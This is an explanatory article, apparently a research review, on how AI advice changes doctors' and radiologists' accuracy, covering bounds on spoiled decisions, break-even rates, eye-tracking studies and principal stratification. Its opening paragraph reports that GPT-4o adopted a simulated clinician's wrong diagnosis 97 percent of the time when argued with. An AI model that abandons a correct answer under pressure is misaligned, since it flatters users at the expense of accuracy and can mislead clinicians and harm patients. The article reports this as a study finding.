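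Arguing with a model can also change its answer. The researchers had a simulated clinician argue with each model, for the correct diagnosis if the model had chosen a wrong one, and for a plausible wrong one if it had been right. GPT-4o switched to the clinician's diagnosis 100 percent of the time when the clinician was right and 97 percent of the time when the clinician was wrong, so a doctor who argues until it agrees learns almost nothing from its agreement. GPT-5 with reasoning turned on switched only 6 to 7 percent of the time when the clinician was wrong, but also only about 27 percent of the time when the clinician was right.

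Two doctors with the same wrong idea may get different help from a model depending on how certain they sound. Flawed input from a clinician lowered the share of runs in which GPT-5 without reasoning listed the correct diagnosis from 75.5 to 65.1 percent, but the loss disappeared when the input began with a statement that the clinician was not confident.

### Three meanings of "the same AI"

When researchers report the average effect of giving several doctors "the same AI", they may mean any of three things.

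Doctors have *the same text* when they can all read identical advice about a patient, as they could within each group of Qazi's trial. The average effect is the effect of offering that text rather than another text or none. If two doctors read the same text and decide differently, differences in the advice can't be the reason.

Doctors use *the same system* when they consult the same model with the same settings and procedure, as they did within each group of Everett and colleagues' trial. The advice can still vary by chance or with what a doctor enters, so the average effect includes how the model responds to each doctor, such as by repeating her mistakes.

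*The same access* means that doctors may use the system however they like, as in Goh and colleagues' trial. The average effect compares doctors without access to all doctors with it, including those who ask a poor question, stop too early or never ask.

Suppose 100 doctors see a patient like the one in case 6, and 40 would make the correct diagnosis unaided. For simplicity, assume that a doctor accepts the correct diagnosis whenever the AI lists it and otherwise keeps her own. The table uses the rates at which GPT-4o listed the correct diagnosis for case 6, which were 90 percent when it was given only the case and 2.2 percent when it was also given a flawed answer.

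| What is the same | How the doctors get advice | Correct diagnoses | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Text** | All read one reply that lists the correct diagnosis | 100 | +60 points |
| **System** | All enter the case and their own answer | 41 | +1 point |
| **Access** | Half of those who know the diagnosis and half of those who don't enter only the case; the rest never ask | 67 | +27 points |

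Each of the three effects is the correct answer to a different question about the same model and patient. A hospital that buys its doctors access to a chatbot would get something like the third effect. If a trial of a fixed text had found a gain of 60 points, the hospital would be disappointed with 27, even though neither the model nor the doctors had become worse.

The effect of access also depends on which doctors consult the chatbot. Access would add 54 correct diagnoses if all 60 doctors who would miss the diagnosis on their own entered the case and nobody else did, but none if only the 40 who already knew the answer entered it.

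## How an average effect is put together, and when it misleads

In the last example, the chatbot never made a decision worse, because doctors kept their own diagnosis unless the chatbot listed the correct one. Real advice corrects some decisions and makes others wrong, and its average effect on accuracy is the share it corrects minus the share it makes wrong. A trial can measure that difference precisely and still leave both shares almost unknown. Whether this matters depends on what a hospital is deciding.

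### Rescued minus spoiled

Let *R* be the share of rescued decisions, *S* the share of spoiled ones, and *K* the share that experts get right both with and without the AI. Unaided accuracy, *a*₀, is made up of *K* and the decisions that the AI would spoil. Accuracy with the AI, *a*₁, is made up of *K* and the decisions that it rescues. So

*a*₀ = *K* + *S*,
*a*₁ = *K* + *R*,
*a*₁ − *a*₀ = *R* − *S*.

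If researchers randomly assign experts to work with or without the AI and compare the groups, they learn *a*₀ and *a*₁, and therefore *R* − *S*. They don't learn *R* or *S*, but they can set limits. A spoiled decision would have been right unaided, so *S* cannot exceed *a*₀. It is also wrong with the AI, so *S* cannot exceed 1 − *a*₁. And if accuracy fell, the AI must have spoiled at least enough decisions to account for the fall. Together,

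max(0, *a*₀ − *a*₁) ≤ *S* ≤ min(*a*₀, 1 − *a*₁).

If experts are right 70 percent of the time both with and without the AI, the AI could have turned anywhere from 0 to 30 percent of decisions from right to wrong. A larger trial would not narrow this range, because it would only estimate the two accuracy rates more precisely. The range is narrower when experts with the AI are nearly always right. If the AI raised their accuracy from 70 to 95 percent, it could have turned at most 5 percent of decisions from right to wrong.

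Economists studied this problem long before anyone applied it to AI advice. Clements, Heckman and Smith (1994) showed in *Making the Most Out Of Social Experiments* that even an ideal experiment generally determines only the mean effect of a programme, not the median effect or the distribution of effects. To get plausible distributions of the effects on women's earnings in one experiment, they had to assume that women who would earn more without the programme would also tend to earn more with it. The published version, *Making The Most Out Of Programme Evaluations and Social Experiments* (Heckman, Smith and Clements, 1997), found that the effects differed considerably between people, but that the classical bounds on their distribution gave little information about how. In *Sharp Bounds on the Distribution of Treatment Effects and Their Statistical Inference*, Fan and Park (2010) developed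 ways to estimate the tightest possible bounds from trial data.

In *What's the Harm?*, Kallus (2022) uses "fraction negatively affected" for the equivalent of the spoiled share when outcomes are either good or bad. He shows that researchers can narrow the bounds on this fraction by calculating them separately for different kinds of cases and then averaging. For example, suppose the AI lowers specialists' accuracy from 100 to 90 percent on the easier half of their scans and raises it from 40 to 50 percent on the harder half. Their overall accuracy is 70 percent with or without the AI, as before.

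Unaided specialists never got an easier scan wrong, so every mistake they made on those scans with the AI is a spoiled decision, and the spoiled share is exactly 10 percent. On the harder scans, the share could be anything from 0 to 40 percent. Over all scans, the AI therefore spoiled between 5 and 25 percent of decisions, instead of between 0 and 30. Kallus proves that data can determine the share exactly only in extreme cases like the easier scans, where the result is certain either with the treatment or without it.

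### Why counting changed answers is not enough

Instead of relying on bounds, researchers could try having each expert decide each case both with and without the AI suggestion. In the British mammography trial, the readers' average accuracy on cancers was consistent with up to 24 percent of decisions changing from right to wrong. When Alberdi and colleagues matched each reader's two decisions, they found that about 7 percent had changed from right to wrong and about 7 percent from wrong to right.

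But experts sometimes change their answers for reasons unrelated to the AI. If a reader ignores the AI, and each of her two readings of a film independently has a 70 percent chance of being right, she will go from right to wrong on 21 percent of the films (0.7 × 0.3) and from wrong to right on another 21 percent. A researcher who counts changed answers would conclude that the AI had corrected about a fifth of her decisions and made another fifth wrong, although it had no effect on her.

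Better measurement would not fully solve this problem, because the definition of a spoiled decision assumes the expert would have given one particular answer unaided. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) examines what harm means when the same patient, treated the same way, could have had a different outcome. In one kind of model it discusses, the treated and untreated outcomes are independent random events, so the probability of harm is above zero even for patients whose chance of recovery the treatment improves.

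If an AI suggestion raises a radiologist's chance of being right on a scan from 70 to 80 percent, there is still a 14 percent probability (0.7 × 0.2) that she would have been right without it and is wrong with it. It seems odd to say the suggestion spoiled that decision, since it improved her chances. When answers vary this much, it is more informative to report how the AI changed the chance of a right answer on each kind of case.

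### The share of right suggestions

The average effect can also be divided by whether the AI was right. Let *p* be the share of cases with a right suggestion, *r* the experts' accuracy on those cases, and *w* their accuracy when the suggestion is wrong. Then

*a*₁ = *p* × *r* + (1 − *p*) × *w*.

If the other figures stay the same, the AI makes no difference on average when *a*₁ equals *a*₀, which happens at

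*p* = (*a*₀ − *w*) / (*r* − *w*).

In the lung scan study by Jussupow and colleagues, novices were right 76.6 percent of the time unaided, 90.5 percent with a right suggestion and 54.5 percent with a wrong one. The break-even share of right suggestions is therefore 22.1 / 36.0, or about 61 percent. The table shows the formula's predictions for other shares.

| Share of right suggestions | Predicted accuracy with the AI | Change from unaided accuracy |
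|---|---|---|
| 50% | 72.5% | −4.1 points |
| 61% | 76.6% | 0 |
| 75% | 81.5% | +4.9 points |
| 90% | 86.9% | +10.3 points |

If the researchers had made a quarter of the suggestions wrong rather than half, and the novices had responded the same way, the apparent effect would have been a gain instead of a loss.

The break-even point of 61 percent is only a rough illustration, because each novice made just one unaided decision. If three more of the 47 had been right, it would be 79 percent, and if three fewer had been right, it would be 44 percent. The figure for the novices' unaided accuracy may also be too low, because they had less practice and information for that decision. If their accuracy under equal conditions was 80 percent, the break-even point would be about 71 percent.

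The formula also assumes that doctors' responses to right and wrong suggestions don't depend on how often the AI is right. These novices had little chance to adapt, since each saw only two suggestions. A doctor who has seen hundreds of right suggestions may check the next one less carefully, so *w* would fall as *p* rises. A doctor who keeps noticing the AI's mistakes may start to ignore it, which would lower *r*.

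The last assumption is that right and wrong suggestions occur on similar cases. Jussupow and colleagues ensured this by assigning the wrong suggestion at random, but real software may fail mainly on difficult scans. A hospital would then need to know the experts' unaided accuracy separately on the cases the AI gets right and on the cases it gets wrong. The average effect is *p* times the gain on the first group minus (1 − *p*) times the loss on the second.

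*Beyond AI advice* contains figures of this kind from ten datasets, covering more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. Some were doctors looking for skin cancer or bowel lesions, and others were lay people judging things like online reviews. The published differences imply that advice raised accuracy by about 5.5 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 5.3 points when it was wrong. Advice would therefore break even if the AI were right in 49 percent of cases. The AI was actually right in 77 percent, which gives an average gain of about 3 points.

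The same data can be used to estimate roughly what share of decisions the AI rescued and what share it spoiled. A right suggestion contradicted the person's first answer in 21 percent of cases, and people switched to it 34 percent of the time, so the AI rescued about 7 percent of all decisions. A wrong suggestion contradicted a right first answer in 13 percent of cases, and people switched to it 20 percent of the time, so the AI spoiled about 2.6 percent. The difference is 4.5 points, compared with 3 in the earlier calculation. The two results need not agree exactly, because this calculation treats a first answer as an unaided decision and both use rounded model estimates.

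### More agreement without better judgement

A new way of displaying advice can raise average accuracy even if people don't get better at recognising wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) showed this by separating how often people followed right advice from how often they rejected wrong advice. Their 240 participants were lay people in Germany and Austria with some experience of buying or evaluating used cars. The researchers recruited them through the online service Prolific and excluded professional dealers and appraisers.

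Each participant judged whether the asking prices of 16 used cars were reasonable or too high, with advice from a language model that was right 75 percent of the time. One group saw only the model's overall verdict. Another also saw its separate verdicts from the photographs and from the car's specifications, with an explanation of each. (Two other groups saw only one of these additions.)

| Decision | Overall verdict only | Separate verdicts and explanations |
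|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 50.8% | 58.0% |
| Rejected right advice | 24.2% | 17.0% |
| Followed wrong advice | 14.1% | 16.1% |
| Rejected wrong advice | 10.9% | 8.9% |
| **All correct decisions** | **61.8%** | **66.9%** |

The group with the fuller display was 5.1 points more accurate. Its members followed right advice more often (77.4 percent, against 67.8) but rejected wrong advice less often (35.4 percent, against 43.8). Mishra and colleagues conclude that the fuller display made people agree with the AI more without helping them tell good advice from bad. The lower rejection rate is uncertain because each participant saw wrong advice only four times, but nothing in the data suggests an improvement.

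Under the reweighting formula, the display would add 7.8 points if the model were right 90 percent of the time, but only 0.6 points if it were right half the time. Participants would have scored 75 percent by always copying the advice, which is more than either group scored. These results don't show how a professional appraiser, let alone a radiologist, would respond. The experiment also had no group without advice, so its four categories don't show how often the advice corrected a mistake or caused one. Someone who rejected correct advice might have made the same mistake without it.

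How often people follow an AI doesn't determine how accurate they are either. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of a choice between two answers, where the AI is right two-thirds of the time and people follow it two-thirds of the time. If they follow every right suggestion and reject every wrong one, they are always right. If they follow every wrong suggestion and reject half of the right ones, they are right only a third of the time.

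### Three ways an average can mislead

The most familiar problem is cancellation, in which changes in opposite directions offset each other in the average. Cancellation explains why the share of adjacent plans did not change in the sepsis experiment, and it would have hidden most of the dose changes in a pooled radiotherapy result. The average can still be accurate, but a small average is not evidence that the AI did little.

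The hospital can fix this by dividing the cases by something it can see before the decision. In the chest X-ray experiment, for example, the probability the AI gave separated the cases where the AI improved radiologists' decisions from those where it made them worse.

An average can also mislead a hospital whose mix of cases or AI advice differs from the study's, even if the AI never makes anyone worse. Suppose the AI raises accuracy by 2 points on routine scans and by 12 on difficult ones. A trial with equal numbers of each will find an average gain of 7 points, but a hospital where only one scan in ten is difficult will gain 3. Researchers often choose difficult cases or add extra errors to the AI's advice, for good reasons. The hospital can correct for this if the researchers publish results separately for each kind of case.

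That correction fails when a new AI changes how experts respond to right or wrong suggestions. Suppose doctors at two hospitals get half of their cases right when the software is wrong. At the first hospital, the doctors compare every suggestion with the scan and catch the half of the errors that are obvious. At the second, half of the doctors never look at the suggestions and get these cases right by themselves, while the other half copy the software.

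An update then leaves the software wrong on the same 20 percent of scans, but its errors now all look plausible. The doctors at the first hospital who used to catch the obvious errors miss these, so accuracy there falls by 10 points. Accuracy at the second hospital stays the same, because half of the doctors still don't look at the suggestions and the other half still copy them. The reweighting formula would have predicted no change at either hospital, since the share of right suggestions was the same. Someone would have needed to know how the doctors were catching errors to foresee the difference.

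This example shows only that experts' routes could matter. None of the studies described so far recorded experts' routes with one AI and then gave the same experts a different AI, so it is unknown how often routes matter in practice, or how much. The evidence for cancellation and unrepresentative mixes is much stronger.

### The case for using the average

In *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, Dawid and Senn (2023) argue that doctors should choose treatments by average effects and ignore how many patients a treatment would help or harm compared with the alternative. The computer scientist Judea Pearl and his colleagues, to whom they were responding, want doctors to consider the probabilities of benefit and harm as well. Dawid and Senn call that approach "dangerously misguided".

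In one example, 49 percent of a group of similar patients recover with a treatment and 21 percent recover without it. The share who would recover only if treated could be anywhere from 28 to 49 percent, and the share who would recover only if untreated could be anywhere from 0 to 21 percent. Whatever the true shares are, 49 percent will recover if doctors treat everyone. If doctors have nothing to distinguish one patient from another, no other policy can lead to more recoveries.

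The same argument applies to a hospital that must either buy an AI for all its radiologists or do without it. If the AI would raise accuracy from 70 to 75 percent, the hospital can expect 750 right decisions in every thousand instead of 700. If the AI makes 100 right decisions wrong, it must also make 150 wrong decisions right. Turning it down to protect the 100 patients would leave the other 150 with wrong decisions, and the hospital could not know in advance who any of them were.

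A rule based only on who does better and who does worse can also lead to contradictions. Sawant and Stensrud (2025) show this in *Counterfactual Harm* with three invented options for tuberculosis. They rank the outcomes from 1 (death) to 6 (a full cure without side effects).

| Option | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| No treatment | One-sixth of patients have outcome 1, five-sixths outcome 4 |
| Strong antibiotics | Half have outcome 2, half outcome 5 |
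| Weak antibiotics | Five-sixths have outcome 3, one-sixth outcome 6 |

Compared with no treatment, strong antibiotics leave at least as many patients better off as worse off. The same is true of weak antibiotics compared with strong ones. Yet at least two-thirds of patients would do better with no treatment than with weak antibiotics. A doctor who switched treatments whenever the change would leave at least as many patients better off as worse off could therefore go from no treatment to strong antibiotics, then to weak ones, and back to no treatment. The average rank is 3.5 for all three options. Comparing averages can never produce such a circle, because it puts every option on a single scale.

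This objection doesn't apply when decisions are simply right or wrong. The average effect is then the rescued share minus the spoiled share, so choosing the option that rescues more decisions than it spoils is the same as choosing by the average. A circle could appear when outcomes are graded, as with the seven-point scores for treatment plans in the sepsis study.

Defenders of averages also have good reason to distrust searches for groups that an AI helps or harms. *Heterogeneity*, a teaching page on trial design, points out that dividing participants into smaller groups requires a larger total sample. Researchers would need about four times as many independent decisions to compare the AI's effect between two equal halves of a trial as precisely as the trial measures the overall effect. Researchers who run independent tests on 15 groups in which the AI has no effect, using the usual 5 percent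 threshold, have a 54 percent chance of at least one false finding. The claim that prompts hindered the six most skilled mammogram readers is fragile because researchers chose the group after seeing the data.

### When the details should change the decision

The argument for the average depends on averaging the right quantity. Average accuracy counts every mistake equally. Suppose an AI prevents 30 false alarms and causes 10 missed cancers. Accuracy rises, but if a missed cancer is ten times as harmful as a false alarm, the AI has done more harm than good. The hospital should then compare average harm instead of average accuracy. Dawid and Senn would accept this, since their approach assigns a value to each outcome when outcomes are more complicated than recovery or no recovery.

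They would also accept different decisions for different kinds of patients. Their method compares average outcomes among patients who share the same known characteristics. If a hospital can hide the AI's predictions on X-rays where they tend to mislead radiologists, it should use the average for each kind of X-ray rather than the average over all X-rays, provided researchers chose the groups in advance or confirmed them on new data.

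People still disagree about whether a spoiled decision is worse than any other wrong one. Kallus argues that nobody can honestly call a change with no average effect "harmless" when it may have hurt many people. *Safe Individualized Treatment Rules with Controllable Harm Rates* (2025) addresses this concern with a rule that limits the share of people a treatment may harm. In effect, the rule subtracts a penalty from the average effect. The penalty is the harmed share multiplied by a number that reflects how much the decision-maker wants to avoid harm.

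A penalty for spoiled decisions, those the AI changes from right to wrong, makes the hospital's choice much harder. If an AI raises accuracy from 70 to 75 percent, it may have spoiled anywhere from 0 to 25 percent of decisions. If each percentage point of spoiled decisions subtracts half a point, the AI's value is between +5 and −7.5 points, so the hospital cannot tell from the two accuracies whether to buy it.

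*Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* (2025) singles out losses that are a sum of separate terms, one for each possible outcome. We can calculate the average of such a loss from experts' accuracy with the AI and their accuracy without it, but we can't calculate the average penalty for spoiled decisions this way, because that penalty depends on whether an expert would be right without the AI and wrong with it on the same case.

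A missed cancer is equally bad for the patient whether or not the radiologist would have found it alone. That is a strong reason to weigh all missed cancers equally when deciding whether to adopt an AI. A hospital might still worry more about decisions the AI turned from right to wrong if they exposed it to lawsuits, or if the losses fell mainly on one group of patients and the gains on another. In the second case, it should look at the average effect for each group, which a trial can measure if the groups are large enough.

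The spoiled share is more useful to someone trying to improve the software or how experts use it, because better protection against the AI's errors could raise accuracy by at most that share.

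## What records of the decision process can and cannot show

A hospital that wants its radiologists to catch more of an AI's errors has to find out why they miss those errors. If they never look at the part of the breast where the cancer is, the hospital could hide the AI's marks until they have searched the whole image. If they look at the cancer but dismiss it because the AI marked nothing, a more thorough search won't help. The final answer is the same in both cases, so it doesn't show which one happened. Researchers have five main ways to record what happens before the answer, and each misses something.

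| Record | What it captures | What it misses | How it may change the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Click log** | What the expert opened, when and in what order | Whether she took it in | Little, unless the researchers hide things behind buttons to log them |
| **Thinking aloud** | Thoughts she puts into words | Automatic steps and anything she leaves out | Slows her down, and on some tasks changes her accuracy |
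| **Eye tracking** | Where she looked and for how long | Whether she recognised what she saw | Probably little, though she knows a camera is following her eyes |
| **First answer before the suggestion** | Her opinion before the AI could influence it | How she reached it, and why she kept or changed it | May make her reluctant to change her mind |
| **Later self-report** | Her own explanation | Steps she forgot or never noticed | None on that case, but perhaps some on the next |

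Suppose a radiologist judges a mammogram normal, then opens an AI suggestion of cancer and keeps her answer. A click log shows that she opened the suggestion, and an eye tracker shows that she looked at the marked spot for two seconds. Comparing her first and final answers shows that the AI didn't change her mind. Only her own account could show whether she judged the spot harmless or barely considered it, and that account may be wrong.

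### Does thinking aloud change the decision?

Psychologists long distrusted people's accounts of their own thinking. In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) argued that the reliability of these accounts depends on what the researcher asks for. People who think aloud report what they are attending to at that moment, which should not change how they think. If a researcher asks for their reasons, they may have to attend to things they would otherwise have ignored, which can change how they think. If the researcher waits until the end of a long session to ask a question such as "How did you do these tasks?", people remember little about individual cases, so they partly infer the answer.

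Ericsson and Simon would also trust some later reports more than others. Someone who merely agrees that she broke a problem into smaller goals may be guessing, but she is more likely to be remembering if she immediately names a particular goal that fits the rest of her work. By that standard, the trainees who picked one of three reasons for changing a BI-RADS score gave weaker evidence than the lung scan participant who wondered during a diagnosis how accurate she and the tool were.

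A later meta-analysis, co-written by Ericsson, pooled 94 studies that compared people who worked in silence with people who spoke as they worked. Across nearly 3,500 participants, the correlation between thinking aloud and performance was −0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. Participants who had to describe or explain their thoughts did better than the silent ones. All forms of speaking tended to slow people down.

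But this zero is also an average, and an earlier experiment found large effects in opposite directions. Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989), in *The validity of verbal protocols*, gave 24 students four kinds of problem. Thinking aloud raised accuracy by 20 percentage points when students chose between two gambles, and lowered it by 14 points when they added three-digit numbers in their heads. It made no significant difference on anagrams or visual puzzles, or over the four tasks together. Ericsson and Simon's theory could explain the lower accuracy on addition, because talking interferes with remembering partial sums, but not the higher accuracy on gambles. Each accuracy figure is based on only six students, though each student solved 45 problems. Russo and colleagues concluded that researchers should test whether thinking aloud affects performance on the task they are studying, and not rely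 on theory.

All participants in the lung scan study thought aloud, so it is unknown whether talking made them more or less likely to follow the AI. The study's closing interviews are weaker evidence than its recordings because they relied on memory. In the experiment by Russo and colleagues, students who described their thoughts immediately after solving a problem forgot or invented a substantial part of them.

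### Where mammogram readers looked

Eye tracking doesn't depend on what people can put into words. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, 2025), 12 breast screening radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer, with and without commercial AI software that scored suspicious regions from 1 to 100. The eye tracker uses infrared reflections from the eyes to calculate which point on the screen a radiologist is looking at, as RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* explains.

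| Average over the 12 radiologists | Without AI | With AI | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the breast they looked at | 11.1% | 9.5% | 0.004 |
| Time spent looking at the lesion | 4.4 s | 5.4 s | 0.006 |
| Time until they first looked at the lesion | 3.4 s | 3.8 s | 0.13 |
| Reading time | 29.4 s | 30.8 s | 0.33 |
| Sensitivity | 81.7% | 87.2% | 0.06 |
| Specificity | 89.0% | 91.1% | 0.46 |

The chance that a radiologist rated a randomly chosen mammogram with cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one also rose, from 93 to 97 percent (p < 0.001).

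Gommers and colleagues call this a more efficient search. The radiologists spent longer on the lesion and less time on the rest of the breast, though they did not reach the lesion any sooner. Gommers suggested to RSNA, the Radiological Society of North America, that low AI scores reassured radiologists and high ones prompted a second look. That fits the averages, but a longer look is not necessarily more successful. *The effects of gaze-display feedback on medical students' self-monitoring and learning* notes that radiologists look longer at places where they miss an abnormality than at those where they correctly detect one.

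The averages also don't show whether all 12 radiologists narrowed their search or only some did. Nor do they show how many decisions the AI changed. The radiologists recognised cancer in 735 of 900 readings without AI and 785 with it. The AI may have corrected 50 decisions and made none wrong, or corrected 165 and made 115 wrong.

AI does not always narrow the search. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, a pilot study of chest X-rays, readers took longer and looked at more of the lungs when the AI's marks were on the screen. The study had only three readers, and the preprint contains a warning against drawing conclusions about how readers differ.

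A narrower search helps if the AI marks the right places, but it could be dangerous if the AI has missed the cancer. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ten readers from the British screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers judged 60 mammograms without AI and again with it six weeks later. The researchers chose the set to include many AI errors. The AI had missed 14 cancers and wrongly marked 14 normal mammograms, while it was right about 26 cancers and six normal cases. As mentioned earlier, the readers' sensitivity fell from 71 to 39 percent on the cancers the AI had missed.

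The percentages are medians over the ten readers. They correspond to about 10 of the 14 missed cancers without AI and five or six with it. Readers improved with AI on the normal mammograms it had wrongly marked, where their median specificity rose from 21 to 39 percent.

The readers' eye movements changed much less. On the missed cancers, readers made 0.44 fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one spot) per second with AI and 0.47 without it. On the wrongly marked normal mammograms, the typical fixation lasted 0.54 seconds with AI and 0.56 without it. (AuntMinnie reports the shorter fixations for the missed cancers, but the researchers' abstract reports them for the normal mammograms.) *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that eye movements did not change when the AI was right.

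Taib and colleagues interpret the lower fixation rate on missed cancers as reduced search effort. But the difference is 13 fixations instead of 14 over 30 seconds, which seems too small to explain four or five more missed cancers. The rate also doesn't show where readers looked. To learn whether they overlooked the cancers or dismissed them, one would need to count how many of the missed cancers each reader had looked at.

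Another weakness is that everyone read the mammograms without AI first, so the readers may have become more reluctant to recall anyone in the second round, regardless of the AI. That would lower sensitivity and raise specificity, as happened here. The AI could also have caused this reluctance. On one normal mammogram, it placed three marks with scores of only 10 to 35 out of 100. Six of the ten readers had wrongly marked something on that mammogram without AI, and only two did with AI. The low scores may have reassured them, but no group read the mammograms twice without AI for comparison.

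### Slow readings and hard cases

With the AI, Taib's readers spent a median of 25 seconds on mammograms with no marks and 34 seconds on those with at least four. The marks may have slowed them down, but a breast with four suspicious areas would probably take longer anyway.

The same problem affects any comparison between routes that experts choose for themselves, even one that avoids the click study's mistake of defining routes partly by their results. Experts choose a route after seeing the case, and usually after seeing the suggestion, so a route's accuracy depends on which experts take it and for which cases.

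Suppose radiologists make 200 readings with AI, 100 of easy scans and 100 of hard ones. They usually read the easy scans quickly and the hard ones slowly.

| | Read quickly | Read slowly |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy scans** | 72 of 80 right (90%) | 19 of 20 right (95%) |
| **Hard scans** | 10 of 20 right (50%) | 48 of 80 right (60%) |
| **All scans** | 82 of 100 right (82%) | 67 of 100 right (67%) |

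Slow readings were more accurate than quick ones on both kinds of scan, by 5 and 10 points. Their overall accuracy was 15 points lower only because most of them were of hard scans. If reading slowly caused these gains, radiologists would get 77.5 percent of scans right by reading them all slowly, against 70 percent by reading them all quickly. A hospital that used the bottom row to discourage slow reading would then make its radiologists less accurate.

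Dividing the scans by difficulty doesn't fully solve the problem. If the best radiologists did most of the slow readings of hard scans, their skill could explain the ten-point gain even if reading slowly didn't help. Researchers can adjust for skill if they have measured it, but a scan may also be hard for a particular radiologist for reasons nobody recorded. As Jiang, Yang and Ding (2022) point out, a comparison based on what people did after treatment began has no valid causal interpretation unless their behavior was, in effect, random.

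An experiment outside medicine shows how much the answer can depend on the method. In *Student Log-Data from a Randomized Evaluation of Educational Technology*, Sales and Pane (2018) analysed records from a trial of algebra software that offered hints on request. In the trial's second year, high school students in schools with the software scored a fifth of a standard deviation higher than those in schools without it. Sales and Pane wanted to know whether the hints contributed. But students who know how to solve a problem seldom ask for help, so frequent requests are partly a sign of weak algebra. To reduce the influence of algebra skill, the researchers counted only questions on which a student had asked for a hint or made an error.

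A comparison of similar students who asked for more or fewer hints suggested that hints lowered test scores, and so did an analysis of how much of the software's effect came through hints. A third method, principal stratification, suggested that students who asked for hints more often may have gained more from the software.

### Grouping decisions by what would have happened

*Principal Stratification in Causal Inference* (Frangakis and Rubin, 2002) proposed a way to compare treatments when something that happens after treatment begins also matters. The method divides people by what they would do under each treatment, not by what they actually did. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) applies this idea to AI suggestions and sorts decisions into four classes.

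| Class | Decision if the suggestion is hidden | Decision if it is visible |
|---|---|---|
| **Always aligned** | Matches the AI | Matches the AI |
| **Never aligned** | Differs from the AI | Differs from the AI |
| **Yielding** | Differs from the AI | Matches the AI |
| **Contrarian** | Matches the AI | Differs from the AI |

Each class is defined by the decisions an expert would make with and without the suggestion, so showing the suggestion can't move a decision from one class to another. If accuracy within a class differs with and without the suggestion, the suggestion caused the difference. But nobody can see which class a particular decision belongs to. A doctor who sees the suggestion and agrees with it may have yielded to it, or she might have given the same answer without it.

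Researchers can still estimate the share of decisions that are yielding if they assume that none are contrarian. Suppose doctors make yes-or-no diagnoses, and the software also runs for doctors who can't see its suggestions. Doctors match the suggestion 60 percent of the time when they can't see it and 80 percent of the time when they can. Under that assumption, the difference means that 20 percent of decisions are yielding.

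Now suppose accuracy rises from 70 to 74 percent. Only yielding decisions changed, so the four-point gain came entirely from that 20 percent, whose accuracy rose by 4/20, or 20 points. In general,

effect on yielding decisions = (*a*₁ − *a*₀) / (*q*₁ − *q*₀),

where *q*₁ and *q*₀ are the shares of decisions that match the AI with and without seeing it.

The same figures give the rescued and spoiled shares, which can't be calculated from the average alone. With only two possible answers, every yielding decision is either rescued or spoiled. The two shares add up to 20 percent, and the rescued share is 4 percentage points larger, so 12 percent of decisions were rescued and 8 percent were spoiled.

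The calculation is only as reliable as its assumption about contrarian decisions. If 5 percent of decisions were contrarian, 25 percent would have to be yielding, for a total of 30 percent changed. The rescued share would then be 17 percent and the spoiled share 13 percent. Contrarian decisions could easily occur even if no one meant to defy the software, because experts sometimes judge the same case differently on different days.

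If the outcome is a patient's health rather than a right answer, the suggestion must also affect the patient only through the recorded decision. According to *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024), this condition fails when a suggestion changes a doctor's effort or timing. The clot detector, for instance, moved suspicious scans up the queue, so a patient could be treated sooner even if the radiologist would have made the same diagnosis without it.

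Critics object that the classes have little practical use because nobody knows who belongs to them. *Causal inference with recurrent and competing events* adds that estimates can depend on assumptions that no real experiment could disprove, because they concern what the same person would do under two treatments at once. A hospital can't show suggestions only for the decisions they would change. At most, it can look for types of case or doctor where suggestions often change the decision and usually improve it when they do.

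Researchers could use the same approach for routes, for example by comparing doctors who would recheck the image after a disagreement with those who would copy the AI. But they can observe rechecking only in the group that has the AI, as in the trials that *GEEPERs* (2022) discusses. For doctors without the AI, researchers would have to predict who would recheck from characteristics such as experience.

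Even a perfect prediction would not show whether getting doctors to use the AI differently would help them. Suppose the AI raises accuracy by 8 points for doctors who recheck its suggestions and by 2 points for those who copy them. Both gains are effects of the AI, but rechecking may not have caused the six-point difference. The doctors who recheck may be better at reading scans, and the copiers might gain nothing if a hospital made them recheck too. The conflicting results about hints could have a similar explanation. Students who often ask for help may gain more from the software as a whole, even if asking for one more hint doesn't help them.

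### Experiments that assign the route

The most direct way to find out whether a route helps is to assign it at random. In the example of slow and quick readings, researchers could require a minimum reading time on a random half of the scans. Both halves would then have about the same mix of easy and hard scans, and of skilled and unskilled radiologists. Comparing them would show the effect of the requirement, which may be smaller than the effect of careful reading because some radiologists would let the time pass without looking again.

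Researchers can randomise access to the AI, the order of the screens, or a step such as comparing the suggestion with the image before answering. The experiments on whether doctors should answer first use this kind of randomisation. According to RSNA, Gommers and colleagues are studying whether AI information should appear when a radiologist opens a case or only on request. If the researchers also track eye movements, they could learn how each option affects the radiologist's search as well as the final answer.

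Having the same expert judge cases twice without AI would also help separate the software's effect from the expert's own inconsistency. In the British mammography trial, about 7 percent of the decisions on cancers changed in each direction when readers had prompts. If a second reading without prompts had changed 5 percent in each direction, inconsistency would explain most of those changes, but if it had changed only 1 percent, most would be due to the software.

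A single repetition doesn't show how people adapt over months. Wang and Baiocchi therefore separate three effects. The *immediate effect* is what the AI changes the first time someone uses it. The *habituation effect* is the difference between using it after long exposure and using it for the first time. The *skilling effect* compares people who lose the AI after long use with people who never had it. If the AI raises accuracy by 6 points on first use but by only 2 after 200 cases, and would still raise new users' accuracy by 6 at that stage, the habituation effect is −4 points.

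To measure all three, Wang and Baiocchi propose giving some people the AI throughout and others no AI. Further groups would start using it at different times, and others would have it from the beginning and lose it at different times. This takes more participants than a two-group comparison. The common alternative, randomly showing or hiding the AI on each case, can mislead because using the AI on earlier cases may already have changed a doctor's unaided decisions.

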